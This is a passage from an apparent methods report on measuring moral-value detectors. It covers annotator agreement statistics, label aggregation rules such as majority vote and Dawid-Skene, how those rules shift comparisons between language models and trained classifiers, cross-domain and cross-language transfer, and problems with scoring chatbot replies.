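It is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree half the time. Skorski and Landowska report these scores:

| Foundation | Tweets | News | Reddit |
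|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Authority | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Any of the five | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

For care, 0.71 corresponds to agreement on about 86% of decisions, and 0.33 to about 67%. This gap is weak evidence that trained students agree more than a crowd does, because the news figures are hard to interpret. A worker looking for care had no reason to highlight a passage about loyalty, and if the data record that as a "no" for loyalty, the worker appears to disagree with the one who was looking for loyalty. The perfect score for "any of the five" also results from the task, because a passage entered the data only if somebody had highlighted it. The Mformer paper gives no agreement rate for the news corpus, on the grounds that its examples are extracts from articles.

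More generally, PABAK can be high even when the labels carry no information about the texts. Suppose two people ignore the texts and each mark sanctity at random in 5% of them. They both say yes 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both say no 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). So they agree on 90.5% of the texts, and their PABAK is 0.81.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each person uses the label:

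κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random annotators, observed and chance agreement are both 0.905, so kappa is zero. Hoover and colleagues report Fleiss's kappa, a version for larger groups, alongside PABAK. For purity in tweets collected for research on hate speech, PABAK was 0.98 and kappa 0.10. Only six of those 4,961 tweets received the purity label, so the annotators agreed mainly that it was absent. For loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets, PABAK was lower, at 0.87, but kappa was 0.64. The high PABAK scores for sanctity and loyalty on Reddit should be read with the same caution, because at least half of the annotators found sanctity in only 2% of the comments and loyalty in 4%, compared with 13% for care.

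Kappa can mislead in the other direction. If two competent annotators each find 80% of the texts with a value and wrongly mark 2% of the rest, their kappa is 0.63 when half of the texts have the value. When one text in a hundred has it, kappa falls to 0.22, although they are reading just as carefully. For rare values, an auditor needs both scores and the rate at which the annotators used the label.

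### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is plain error, such as a misclick or a tweet read too fast. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) uses two measures to look for such noise. The entropy of a text's labels is zero when all annotators agree and highest when they are evenly split. The silhouette coefficient, calculated for each annotator's label, measures how well an item fits its own group compared with other groups. Classifiers improved on three moral foundations datasets when the researchers removed labels that these measures identified as noisy. This suggests that many of the removed labels were unhelpful for training, but it doesn't prove they were careless, because attentive annotators who read an ambiguous tweet differently can produce the same entropy as a group in which one person wasn't paying attention.

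Annotators also disagree because the categories overlap. The coding guide for the Twitter corpus discusses a message about praying for someone's recovery, which could belong to purity because of the prayer, to care because of its purpose, or to both. Hoover and colleagues found that annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a foundation was present but much less on which one was dominant, and they advise against asking annotators to choose a dominant one.

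Annotators can change how broadly they apply a category as they work with it. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralizing language in several genres, five people annotated the same texts using the same detailed instructions. Two student assistants with a few months' experience found moralizing in 23% to 24% of the texts. Three experts, who had worked on the project for one to more than two years, found it in 38% on average. Pairs of experts also agreed more than other pairs did. The experts may have learned to notice subtler cases, but they may also have absorbed the views of the project leader, who was one of the three.

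Short texts often lack the context needed to tell which value they express. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a post that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". If a secular liberal wrote it, it would probably be a complaint about women's rights, and so about fairness. If a conservative Christian wrote it, it would probably be an objection to abortion, perhaps based on purity. Annotators can't see who the writer was. Under the guide, they should rely mainly on explicit signals and infer intent only when they have strong grounds. A purely literal reading also fails, because someone who wants to "murder" a dog for being so cute isn't expressing harm. Agreement also varies by subject. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, kappa was high for about half of the topics, probably because these were explicitly moral, and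 lower for the rest.

Annotators' own moral and cultural outlook is the most interesting possible cause of disagreement, and the hardest to isolate. Hoover and colleagues suspected that annotators' political views would affect how they label values in political tweets, even if not how they label restaurant reviews. Hoover's and Trager's teams therefore had their annotators fill out questionnaires, but neither corpus paper reports testing whether the answers predict the labels.

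A common precaution is to recruit a demographically mixed panel. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of the moral judgements behind "cancelling" people, gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. It found no significant relationship between annotators' scores on a moral foundations questionnaire and their gender, age or role as stakeholders, although a small panel can fail to show a real relationship. A panel balanced by age and gender could therefore still be lopsided in its moral views. The same annotators agreed moderately on the stance of a text, scoring 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. They scored only 0.22 on whether the text was acceptable, which requires a moral judgement of their own.

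Ren and colleagues tried to predict how each annotator of the Twitter corpus would label a text. Their model combines a shared text encoder, BERT, with a layer that has separate parameters for each annotator. The simple version has three parameters per annotator, which raise or lower the scores for "virtue", "vice" and "absent". The larger version gives each annotator a full set of weights, applied to the encoder's output. Without any information about the annotator, BERT predicted individual labels with a macro-F1 of 0.626. The simple version reached 0.668 and the larger one 0.728.

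Knowing the annotator's identity helps predict the labels, so a good part of the disagreement must be systematic rather than random error. The gains were largest for authority and sanctity, at almost 20 points of F1 averaged over virtue and vice, and smallest for fairness, at about 7. The patterns of disagreement also differ between foundations. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets both leaned towards marking harm and away from marking care, but for fairness, one used the virtue label less than expected and the other used it more. A general tendency to mark many or few labels can't explain that.

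These results still don't show that moral outlook is the cause. Ren and colleagues had no access to the annotators' questionnaires. When they replaced the three learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label, the model performed about equally well, so the gain in the simple version may reflect labelling habits more than moral views. Some groups of annotators also had few or no tweets in common, because they worked on different topics. The model can therefore partly infer a tweet's topic from who labelled it, and each foundation is much more common in some topics than in others.

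### Turning several labels into one

Most classifiers train on a single reference label per text, and most tests use one too. An aggregation rule produces this label from the annotators' individual labels.

The most common rule is majority vote, though researchers define "majority" differently. For the Twitter and Reddit corpora, half of the annotators is enough, so a label that two out of four people chose counts as present. Among the election tweets, nearly all of which had four annotators, 61% of the majority labels from even-numbered groups were ties. The Weibo corpus requires two out of three. Guo and colleagues discarded tweets without a majority and, after this and other preprocessing, kept 18,991 of roughly 30,000 tweets on the six topics they used. Discarding such tweets leaves a test set that is easier than the texts a detector will process in practice.

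Under the any-annotator rule, a label counts as present if at least one annotator chose it. The reasoning is that moral signals are often subtle, so one attentive reader may notice something the others missed.

An example shows how far apart these rules can be. Suppose that 10% of texts express a value, and that each annotator misses it in 50% of those texts and wrongly marks it in 6% of the others. These rates are close to what Skorski and Landowska estimate for human annotators. If three people read each text and make their errors independently, the probability that a text with exactly one positive vote has the value is:

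(0.1 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5²) ÷ (0.1 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 3 × 0.06 × 0.94²) = 0.0375 ÷ 0.1806 ≈ 0.21

The factor 3 is there because any of the three people could have cast the positive vote. The same calculation for every possible number of votes gives these results for 1,000 texts:

| Positive votes | Texts with the value | Texts without it | Probability that the value is present |
|---|---|---|---|
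| 0 | 12.5 | 747.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 37.5 | 143.1 | 21% |
| 2 | 37.5 | 9.1 | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.2 | 98% |

The value is present in 100 texts. The any-annotator rule marks 240 texts, most of them wrongly, while majority vote marks 59 and misses half of the true cases. Adding annotators makes the any-annotator rule less reliable, because each one may raise a false alarm. With three annotators, 17% of the texts without the value get at least one vote, and with five, 27% do. When four annotators split evenly, the probability that the text has the value is 69%, compared with 80% when two out of three vote for it.

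The rules also affect how good a detector appears to be. A perfect detector would mark exactly the 100 texts with the value, but it would seem to miss 64% of the cases when scored against the any-annotator labels and 16% when scored against the majority labels.

The Dawid-Skene method, named after two statisticians, works with probabilities instead of counting votes. It treats the true label as unknown and estimates how likely each possibility is:

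P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θⱼ

Here πₖ is the share of texts whose true label is k, and each θ is the probability that a particular annotator would give the answer they gave if k were true. The example above did this calculation with known error rates. In practice they are unknown, so the method estimates them and the prevalence πₖ from the labels. Annotators who usually agree with the others get low estimated error rates, and their votes count for more. If one of the three annotators misses only 20% of cases and has 1% false alarms, a positive vote from that annotator raises the probability to 72%, even if the other two say no. With three ordinary annotators, a single positive vote gives 21%.

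Skorski and Landowska use a Bayesian version, which starts from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Without an assumption like this, the method couldn't distinguish a group of accurate annotators from a group that consistently gives the opposite of the right answer.

### How the rule changed the verdict on language models

In 2025 the same two researchers published two studies of how well language models detect moral foundations, and the conclusions point in opposite directions.

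In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) compared prompted models from Anthropic and OpenAI with trained DeBERTa classifiers on the Twitter and Reddit corpora. Both the test labels and the classifiers' training labels counted a value as present if any annotator had marked it. The prompted models missed many cases, especially of loyalty and sanctity, and Skórski and Landowska conclude that these models systematically under-detect moral content. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 missed 64.6% of the tweets labelled with sanctity, and its F1 was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for the trained classifier.

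*Beyond Human Judgment* covers all three corpora and uses the Bayesian labels. It tests Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which mostly ranked in the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy. On average, the models missed 19.4% of cases and human annotators missed 52.7%, but the models had a higher false positive rate, at 16.1% against 10.1%. In this paper, Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 7.8% of the tweets labeled with sanctity.

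So the same model, on the same category in the same corpus, misses about two thirds of the cases in one study and one in thirteen in the other. Its false positive rate for sanctity is similar in both, at 9.5% and 12.2%. The reference labels explain the gap in misses better than a difference in prompts does. The precision and recall in the first study imply that 22% of the tweets counted as expressing sanctity under the any-annotator rule, whereas individual annotators had used that label only 9% of the time, by Ren and colleagues' count. Many of the "missed" cases were probably tweets that one person had marked and two or three others had not. A difference in prompts is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because when Skórski and Landowska gave the model a prompt that encouraged it to mark more foundations, its misses fell only to 41.7%, and its false positives more than doubled, to 21.9%.

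The any-annotator labels also favoured the trained classifier, because it could learn from thousands of examples how generous the rule was, while the language models had only a prompt. But the second study doesn't settle the question in the language models' favour either.

The models did much worse at judging whether a text has any moral content, meaning at least one of the five foundations. On the tweets, they ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentile of annotators. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 was at the 57th percentile and the other two were at the 14th. Only six people labelled that corpus, so the 14th percentile seems to mean last place out of seven. All three models ranked near the top on the news passages, but Skorski and Landowska warn that all of those passages count as moral.

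The label for thin morality may help explain the poor Reddit results. By majority vote, annotators gave it to 15% of the comments, more than any single foundation, but it isn't counted as one of the five foundations. Skorski and Landowska present one comment as a human oversight because Claude marked all five foundations and no annotator marked any. Its writer calls a therapist's breach of confidence immoral and disrespectful. This is clearly a moral judgement, but it could be a clear example of thin morality.

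The averages also hide some high false positive rates. When labeling tweets for care, the three models wrongly marked it in 28% to 36% of the tweets that lacked it, compared with 7% for people. Errors like these can greatly inflate a count of how often a value occurs.

More fundamentally, the Bayesian method treats each model as another annotator, so the model's answers help determine the estimated truth. In the earlier example, a text with one positive vote from three people had a 21% probability of expressing the value. Suppose a language model joins the panel, and the method has estimated that it misses 10% of texts that express the value and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The probability rises to 70% if the model labels the text positive and falls to 3% if it labels it negative. The model's label now settles the disputed cases, so the model matches the estimated truth in those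 cases and looks accurate. For most news passages, the panel would consist of one person and the model.

### What if annotators make the same mistakes?

The Dawid-Skene formula multiplies the annotators' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. Skorski and Landowska report no test of this assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Students who train together learn the same habits, and they read the same text, with the same missing context and misleading words.

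Suppose instead, in the same example, that a fifth of the texts without the value contain a misleading cue, such as a joke about murder. Each annotator is misled by the cue 30% of the time and makes no false positives on the other texts. Each person's overall false positive rate is still 6%. But when two of the three annotators vote positive, the probability that the value is present falls from 80% to 52%, because the same cue may have misled both of them. A program that treats their errors as independent would still calculate 80%.

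Annotators can also all miss the same thing. If they all overlook an indirect appeal to authority, the method will treat their agreement as strong evidence that the appeal is absent, and will count it as an error when a model marks one. That would make the models look worse than they are. To check for this, Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review some posts in which a model had marked far more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the model in most cases. This fits with the finding that experts mark more moralizing than students. But the review covered only posts where the model had marked more, so it couldn't show how often the models miss moral content.

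According to Skorski and Landowska, Luana Bulla and colleagues reached a third result earlier in 2025. They concluded that language models were better than people after using a strict majority rule that left out the more ambiguous texts. Comparing the same model outputs under all of the rules would most directly separate the effect of the labels from that of the models, but none of these studies does this.

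### Keeping the disagreement or choosing one answer

Some researchers think a single reference label is the wrong goal when annotating values. Hoover and colleagues argue that when trained annotators disagree about a moral foundation, its link to the text may be weak or may hold only under certain conditions. Training annotators until they agree would hide this without making the labels more accurate. The team still used majority vote for its own baseline tests because it is simple and familiar, and suggested that others try more sensitive methods.

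Soft labels are one way to preserve the information. If one annotator in three marks loyalty, the label is 0.33 instead of 0 or 1. A classifier can train on this label with the usual loss function. The loss is lowest when the classifier's output is also 0.33, so it learns to give intermediate scores to texts that divide people. A vote share like this estimates what proportion of readers would see the value, but with three annotators it is very rough, since it can take only four values. Dawid-Skene probabilities can also serve as soft labels, but they estimate how likely the value is to be "really" there, which makes sense only if the question has a right answer. In the worked example, one vote in three gives a soft label of 0.33 by vote share and 0.21 by Dawid-Skene.

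Predicting each annotator's labels separately preserves even more. It could reveal, for example, that readers with one labelling pattern find authority in a chatbot's replies and readers with another do not. Evidence that separate predictions improve detection is mixed. Ren and colleagues obtained large gains on the tweets, but Trager and colleagues found only modest ones on Reddit, mainly for annotators who often departed from the majority.

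A model that is better at predicting individual annotators can also be worse at predicting the group's label. Ren and colleagues got a single label from their model by averaging its predictions for all 23 annotators. The simple version did about as well as an ordinary classifier trained on aggregated labels, but the larger version, which had predicted individuals best, did substantially worse. They attribute this to gaps in the data, because the model had to guess how annotators would label tweets on topics they had never worked on. In an audit of chatbot conversations, the model would have to make the same kind of guess about every text.

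There are also good reasons to want one reference label. An audit that counts values needs a rule for what to count, and two audits are comparable only if they use the same rule. Some minority answers should also be discarded because they are slips or come from annotators who misunderstood the definition, which further training can correct. If an auditor has defined "authority" precisely for the audit, an annotator who sincerely uses a different meaning has still made a mistake. This argument is stronger for a narrow question, such as whether a reply tells the user to obey a supervisor, than for a broad one, such as whether it "expresses authority".

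Auditors who commission their own labels can postpone choosing a rule for combining them by storing every annotator's answers and calculating the detector's error rates under several rules. If the detector misses 60% of the texts that at least one annotator marked as expressing a value, but 15% of those that a majority marked, most of the difference comes from texts on which annotators disagreed. Someone should read those texts before blaming the detector. To compare a model with people fairly, the auditor can leave out one annotator at a time and test both that person and the model against the remaining annotators, so that neither contributes to the reference labels. This works better with more than three annotators per text, since leaving one out of three means only two provide the reference.

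## How well detectors transfer to new topics, languages and machine-written text

Most of the labels described so far are for tweets, news, Reddit comments and short arguments, but an audit runs the detector on chatbot replies. Each of these is a separate domain, a kind of text with its own topic, style and source. Detectors usually lose accuracy outside the domains in their training data, and an auditor can't tell how much from a good score within those domains.

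### What changes between domains

The same word can signal different values in different debates. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) give the example of "taxes", which may point to authority on a libertarian blog and to community on a socialist one. People can also express the same value in different words. When the topic is driving, they discuss safety in terms of seat belts and speed limits, but when it is COVID-19, they talk about masks and distancing. A classifier trained on the driving debate has no examples that connect masks with safety.

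Values also become more or less common. Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, counted the labels in the seven topics of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. "Non-moral" made up 13% of the labels on tweets about Hurricane Sandy and 92% on tweets collected for research on hate speech. This matters because a classifier's output partly reflects how common the value was in its training data. If nothing but the prevalence changes, the correct adjustment is:

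new odds = old odds × (odds of the value in the new domain ÷ odds in the old one)

Suppose 20% of the training texts express loyalty, and the classifier gives a text a 0.5 probability of expressing it. In a domain where only 2% of texts express loyalty, the same evidence justifies a probability of only about 0.08. An auditor who keeps the old threshold will get many more false alarms per true case.

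Annotators may apply the same label differently, as the students and crowd workers who annotated the three main corpora did, and researchers combine their annotations by different rules. Liscio and colleagues count a label if half of the annotators chose it, while *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* counts it if even one did. A classifier trained on labels that needed only one annotator will seem to raise false alarms on a test set that required half, even if it handles the new texts as well as the old.

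### Training on six topics and testing on a seventh

The main transfer experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used small encoders such as BERT. Their scores are now out of date, but the experiments still show most clearly what goes wrong in transfer, because the researchers knew exactly which labelled texts each classifier had trained on, which is rarely true of a hosted language model.

Liscio and colleagues treated each of the seven Twitter topics in turn as the new domain and the other six as the old domains. They trained BERT in four ways and tested each version on both the new and old domains. The scores below are averages over the seven choices of new domain. Micro-F1 pools all decisions, so common labels, especially "non-moral", dominate it. Macro-F1 here covers the non-moral label as well as the ten virtues and vices.

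| Training data | New topic, micro / macro | Six old topics, micro / macro |
|---|---|---|
| Six old topics | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.66 |
| New topic only | 0.73 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.31 |
| Old topics, then the new one | 0.74 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| All seven together | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.66 |

The classifier transferred fairly well to a new topic after training on six varied ones, but poorly to the other six after training on only one. Training on the old topics and then on the new one worked best for the new topic, but it lowered macro-F1 on the old topics from 0.66 to 0.55. This effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, occurs because the later training overwrites some of what the classifier had learned. The drop was largest, from 0.66 to 0.42, when the new topic was hate speech, which had few moral labels.

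The averages also obscure two topics where the classifier did worse than a program that labels every tweet non-moral. On the hate speech tweets, the classifier trained on the other six topics had a micro-F1 of 0.84, while the program would score 0.92. On tweets about the Baltimore protests, the scores were 0.63 and 0.65. Most tweets in both topics are non-moral, so a classifier trained on more moralising material labels too many tweets as moral.

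Many errors in value detection are close calls, where at least one annotator agreed with the classifier. Close calls made up a smaller share of errors on unfamiliar topics. The share of errors that no annotator agreed with was 20% when the classifier had trained on the topic itself and 40% when it had trained only on the other six topics.

Transfer can fail even within one website and one annotation project. In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) trained separate classifiers on the three parts of the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus: everyday life, US politics and French politics. The classifier trained on US politics had an overall F1 of 0.75 on French politics, but that average is dominated by the roughly 80% of comments that are non-moral. Its F1 was 0.06 for authority and 0.05 for purity. OpenAI's GPT-3, prompted without any examples, reached 0.21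 and 0.07 on the same comments. The overall score would therefore mislead someone choosing a detector to study authority in French politics.

### Comparing what classifiers learned

*What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tomea, a method for finding which words cause a classifier's low score on a new topic. Tomea starts with two classifiers, each trained on a different topic. For every word in a tweet, it measures how much leaving the word out changes the prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other words. It then adds up these effects across all tweets to produce a word list for each virtue and vice, with a number for how strongly each word pushes the classifier towards that label.

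Tomea then compares the lists from two topics. After putting the numbers on a common scale, it calculates a distance for each virtue or vice:

m = √[Σ (a − b)²] ÷ n

Here a and b are a word's effects in the two topics, the sum runs over all words that occur in both lists, and n is the number of such words. The overall distance between the topics combines all ten:

d = √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀²)

Tweets from the Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter movements were similar in most respects but differed on subversion. Black Lives Matter writers tended to approve of it, and their typical words for it were "encourage" and "defiance", while All Lives Matter writers condemned it, typically with words like "overthrow" and "mayhem". A detector that outputs only "authority/subversion" would give both groups' tweets the same label.

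To check Tomea's distances, 159 crowd workers looked at the ten strongest words from three topics at a time and decided which two topics were more alike. Their answers correlated moderately with Tomea's distances, at about 0.4. The overall distance was a better guide to accuracy, as classifiers transferred better between closer topics, with a correlation of 0.79. However, Tomea needs a classifier trained on labelled texts from both domains, so auditors can use it to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one while they have no labels for chatbot replies.

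### Pooling, reweighting and hiding the source

The obvious remedy is to pool all the labelled texts one can find. It often helps, but it can also teach a classifier something false. Guo and colleagues warn of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data contradicts the pattern in every part. The following counts are invented:

| Collection | Texts with the word "home" | Texts without it |
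|---|---|---|
| Hurricane tweets | 480 of 800 express care (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| News sentences | 20 of 200 (10%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

Within each collection, care is less likely in texts that contain "home", but in the pooled data it is more likely in those texts, because both the word and care are common in hurricane tweets. A classifier can learn this misleading connection and then apply it to replies about home insurance.

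Guo and colleagues measured the effect of pooling training data on the Twitter corpus, using F1 weighted by how common each label is. BERT scored 0.20 after training on tweets about COVID-19, 0.31 after training on tweets by members of the US Congress, and 0.35 after training on both. Adding the large news corpus lowered the score to 0.31. An older method that compares a text's words with a moral dictionary, without training on labelled texts, scored 0.38.

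Huang, Wormley and Cohen gave more weight to the training texts that resemble the new domain. One part of their system estimates the probability that a tweet belongs to the target topic. This probability multiplies the tweet's contribution to the training loss for the part that learns the moral labels, so a tweet with a weight of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with 0.2. This raised BERT's average F1 over the seven topics from 0.76 to 0.77, with gains ranging from 0.005 to 0.036. The paper's headline figure of up to 12.1% is larger because it also averages in weaker comparisons.

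The method's reasoning is less well supported than its results. It assumes that topics with similar language also have similar moral labels. The paper describes this relationship as strong, but its test found no significant correlation (0.17, p = 0.49). The paper also reports a similarity of 0.021 between the moral labels of Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter tweets, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, but the label percentages in the same paper give about 0.97. The published figures look like distances rather than similarities, which would reverse the claim that the two movements differ greatly in their moral labels.

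Domain-adversarial training takes another approach and tries to remove the clues that reveal where a text came from. In the version by Guo and colleagues, training works like this:

1. BERT turns each text into a list of numbers.
2. A value classifier uses these numbers to predict the moral labels. Rare labels get extra weight, equal to the number of texts without the label divided by the number with it.
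3. A domain classifier uses the same numbers to predict which collection the text belongs to.
4. The domain classifier learns to get better at this, while BERT's weights change in the opposite direction, to make its task harder.
5. Two penalties keep the numbers close to BERT's original output, so that the process doesn't erase the meaning of the text along with its source.

The quantity that BERT's training reduces is:

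loss = value loss + penalties − λ × domain loss

Because of the minus sign, BERT's loss falls when the domain classifier does worse, and λ sets the weight of this effect. Steps 3 and 4 can use texts from the new domain that have no moral labels, which suits an auditor with plenty of unlabelled replies.

With all three other collections as training data, the full method raised the F1 on the Twitter corpus from 0.31 to 0.43. The adversarial part reached only 0.33 without the extra weight for rare labels, so most of the gain came from that weighting. Every method did poorly on the news corpus, where none scored above 0.21, whatever the training data.

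The extra weight can also make a detector useless for counting. Guo and colleagues trained one version on COVID-19 tweets and tested it on 370 tweets by members of Congress, 36 of which expressed authority. It found 97% of those 36, but its precision was 0.12, so it must have marked authority in about 290 of the 370 tweets.

If care is common in one collection and rare in another, it helps identify a text's source, so training that removes every clue to the source will also remove part of the moral signal.

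*MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to three social media platforms. When the training data included all three, the average F1 over ten virtues and vices was 0.45 without the adversarial part and 0.48 with it. After training on Twitter and Reddit only, the scores on Facebook posts about vaccination were 0.22 without it and 0.24 with it. GPT-4 scored 0.25 on the same posts with a prompt and no training. These last three scores are too close to rank, since each has a margin of about 0.03. GPT-4 did clearly better on liberty, scoring 0.39 against 0.19 for both trained versions. The nine researchers who labelled the Facebook posts also had difficulty agreeing, with a kappa of 0.32.

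Mformer (2023) relies on varied training data instead. It uses a separate RoBERTa classifier for each foundation, trained on a combined 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments without any special treatment of the domains. On held-out texts from these sources, the AUC was 0.83 to 0.85. In tests on four new collections, it stayed at 0.81 to 0.86 for 320 online arguments. For 115 one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, it ranged from 0.75 for loyalty to 0.95 for authority. It was lower on two large sets of moral rules of thumb, at 0.70 to 0.80 and 0.65 to 0.75.

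Mformer's developers reasonably suspect noisy labels in the last two sets. Mformer gave "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" a high score for fairness, which counted as an error because the annotators had not chosen that label. It is less clear how much the breadth of the training data contributed. Mformer's AUC was up to 17% higher than that of the next-best method, logistic regression, but both were trained on the same texts, so the difference reflects Mformer's stronger encoder. In *MoVa*, a prompted language model did better than Mformer on most of the unseen texts.

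### Other languages

Labelled texts are scarce outside English, though a few collections exist, such as the Chinese posts in the Weibo corpus. Researchers have therefore tried translating English resources into other languages.

In the newest test, *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 labelled tweets and Reddit comments into Polish for about $200. He then trained one simple classifier on the English texts and another on the Polish ones, and tested each on held-out texts in its own language. If translation had destroyed the moral cues, the Polish classifier should have done much worse than the English one.

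It did only slightly worse. On Reddit, the AUC for care fell from 0.850 to 0.843 and for sanctity from 0.766 to 0.765. Authority had the largest overall losses, from 0.801 to 0.785 on Reddit and from 0.837 to 0.818 on Twitter. The largest single drop was 0.047, for authority in the All Lives Matter tweets. Small gaps on the hate speech tweets mean little because the English classifier was close to chance on them, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.60.

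Some translations changed the tone. In one Reddit post, a neutral phrase about sleeping with someone became a coarse one in Polish, which could plausibly affect a detector of sanctity. A Claude Sonnet model found no problems in 95% of a sample of translations, but a Claude Sonnet model had also done the translating, so the check may have missed mistakes that such models tend to make.

The more serious limitation is that the Polish texts kept the labels given to the English originals, and no Polish speaker relabelled them. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can recover American students' judgements from a translation, but not whether Polish readers would make the same judgements. Skórski attributes the gap in authority to real differences in how Poles express it. Since every text began as an English post, translation or the multilingual encoder is a more likely cause.

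An auditor of Polish chatbot replies would also face a different task, because the replies would be written in Polish from the start, with idioms that no translated tweet contains. The auditor could train a detector on Skórski's translations, translate the replies into English for an English detector, or prompt a language model to label the Polish directly. Skórski's results support the first option for social media posts. They don't cover the other two, and he warns that language models can reason inconsistently about morality across languages.

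Word lists can also be adapted to other languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes a translation of the eMFD dictionary into several languages. A translation model converted each word stem, then translated the result back into English as a check, and native speakers reviewed the doubtful cases. This process catches wrong translations but misses words that have the same meaning with a different moral weight, because each word keeps the score it got from American crowd workers reading English news. For example, another language may have an exact equivalent of "duty" that its speakers mostly use for customs charges.

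### Long, polite and balanced replies

Suppose a chatbot gives the tired nurse a more typical answer: "I'm so sorry you're worn out. Many people feel they owe it to their colleagues to step in, and that's understandable. Others put their family first. It may help to talk to your manager about the rota." A detector could label the sympathy as care, the mentions of colleagues and family as loyalty, and the mention of the manager as authority, even though the reply recommends almost nothing. The shorter reply, which told the nurse that covering every shift was not a duty, took a much clearer position but might get the same labels.

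Politeness is a particular problem because models use it so regularly. If a detector treats "I'm so sorry" as care, it will find care in nearly every reply to an unhappy user, and a more courteous model will seem to value care more. Hedging can also lead a detector to count values that a reply only attributes to other people. A strict annotator would not count "Many people feel they owe it to their colleagues" as expressing loyalty, but a detector might. Replies that present both sides of an issue add to the problem because they contain the vocabulary of both.

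Tweets in Mformer's training set average 19 tokens, news sentences 28 and Reddit comments 42, whereas chatbot replies often run to several hundred. Some trained detectors also cut off long texts. Guo and colleagues cut them off at 50 tokens and Preniqi and colleagues at 150, so their detectors would process the sympathetic opening of a long reply but not the advice at the end.

Splitting the reply into sentences avoids this but multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly marks a value in 5% of sentences, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mark in a reply of 20 sentences is:

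1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice errors tend to cluster in the same replies, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

Tweets and chatbot replies also differ in moral tone. Huang, Wormley and Cohen counted 72 virtue labels for every 100 vice labels across the seven Twitter topics. People on Twitter mostly express fairness by accusing somebody of cheating. A chatbot is more likely to suggest "a split that works for both of you", and a classifier that learned fairness from accusations may miss it.

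### How few tests use human labels on model answers

These are reasons to expect detectors to transfer poorly, but measurements would be better evidence. Very few studies have compared a value detector with human labels on model-written text. Two appeared in the autumn of 2026, and both tested labelling models.

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 51 people each rated how strongly each of ten model responses expressed six values, on a scale from 1 to 6. For each response, three of the values were relevant to the situation and three were not. Some responses were ordinary, and others came from a model steered towards particular values. A labelling model rated the same responses on the same scale, which gave 3,060 pairs of ratings. The human and model ratings correlated at 0.48 overall, 0.44 for the ordinary responses and 0.51 for the steered ones.

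The paper concludes that the automatic ratings track human judgement, but the match is loose. A correlation of 0.48 means that one set of ratings accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other (0.48²). Part of the remaining variation must come from disagreement among people, which no detector could remove. The lower figure is more relevant for most audits, because users normally receive ordinary responses.

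*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports closer agreement. Ten language models answered questions that set values against each other, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The researchers compared its scores with those of another labelling model and three students. The correlation between each pair of raters was between 0.74 and 0.80, so GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. Questions that set values in conflict probably make it easier to see which value an answer favours. The students all studied data science, which may also have made their judgements more alike than those of 51 members of the public.

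The labelled chatbot answers in *MoVa* are a third source of evidence. Mformer's results on rules of thumb are sometimes relevant too, because one of the two sets of rules concerns chatbot replies to questions from Reddit. But in that set Mformer scored the rules, such as the one about unjust wars, not the replies.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for evaluating the values of language models, says open-ended answers are hard to assess because large commercial models are biased towards common values and adapt poorly to unfamiliar lists of values, while small trained models can't cope with the many ways of expressing a value. Its detector, CLAVE, combines the two. A large model first summarises the idea behind an answer, such as encouraging people to succeed, and a smaller trained model then matches that idea to a value, in this case achievement. This division is sensible, but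 an error in the summary will carry over into the label.

None of these results gives auditors an error rate they could use. Correlations show whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A labelling model that rated every value one point too high would have the same correlation with human ratings as one that matched them exactly, but it would greatly inflate the count of replies that express each value.

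### A test before the audit

An auditor has to measure the detector's errors on a sample of the texts being audited. The sample should contain full replies along with the user's questions, and at least three people should label each reply using the same definitions as the detector. The auditor should decide in advance whether a value counts if the reply only mentions it.

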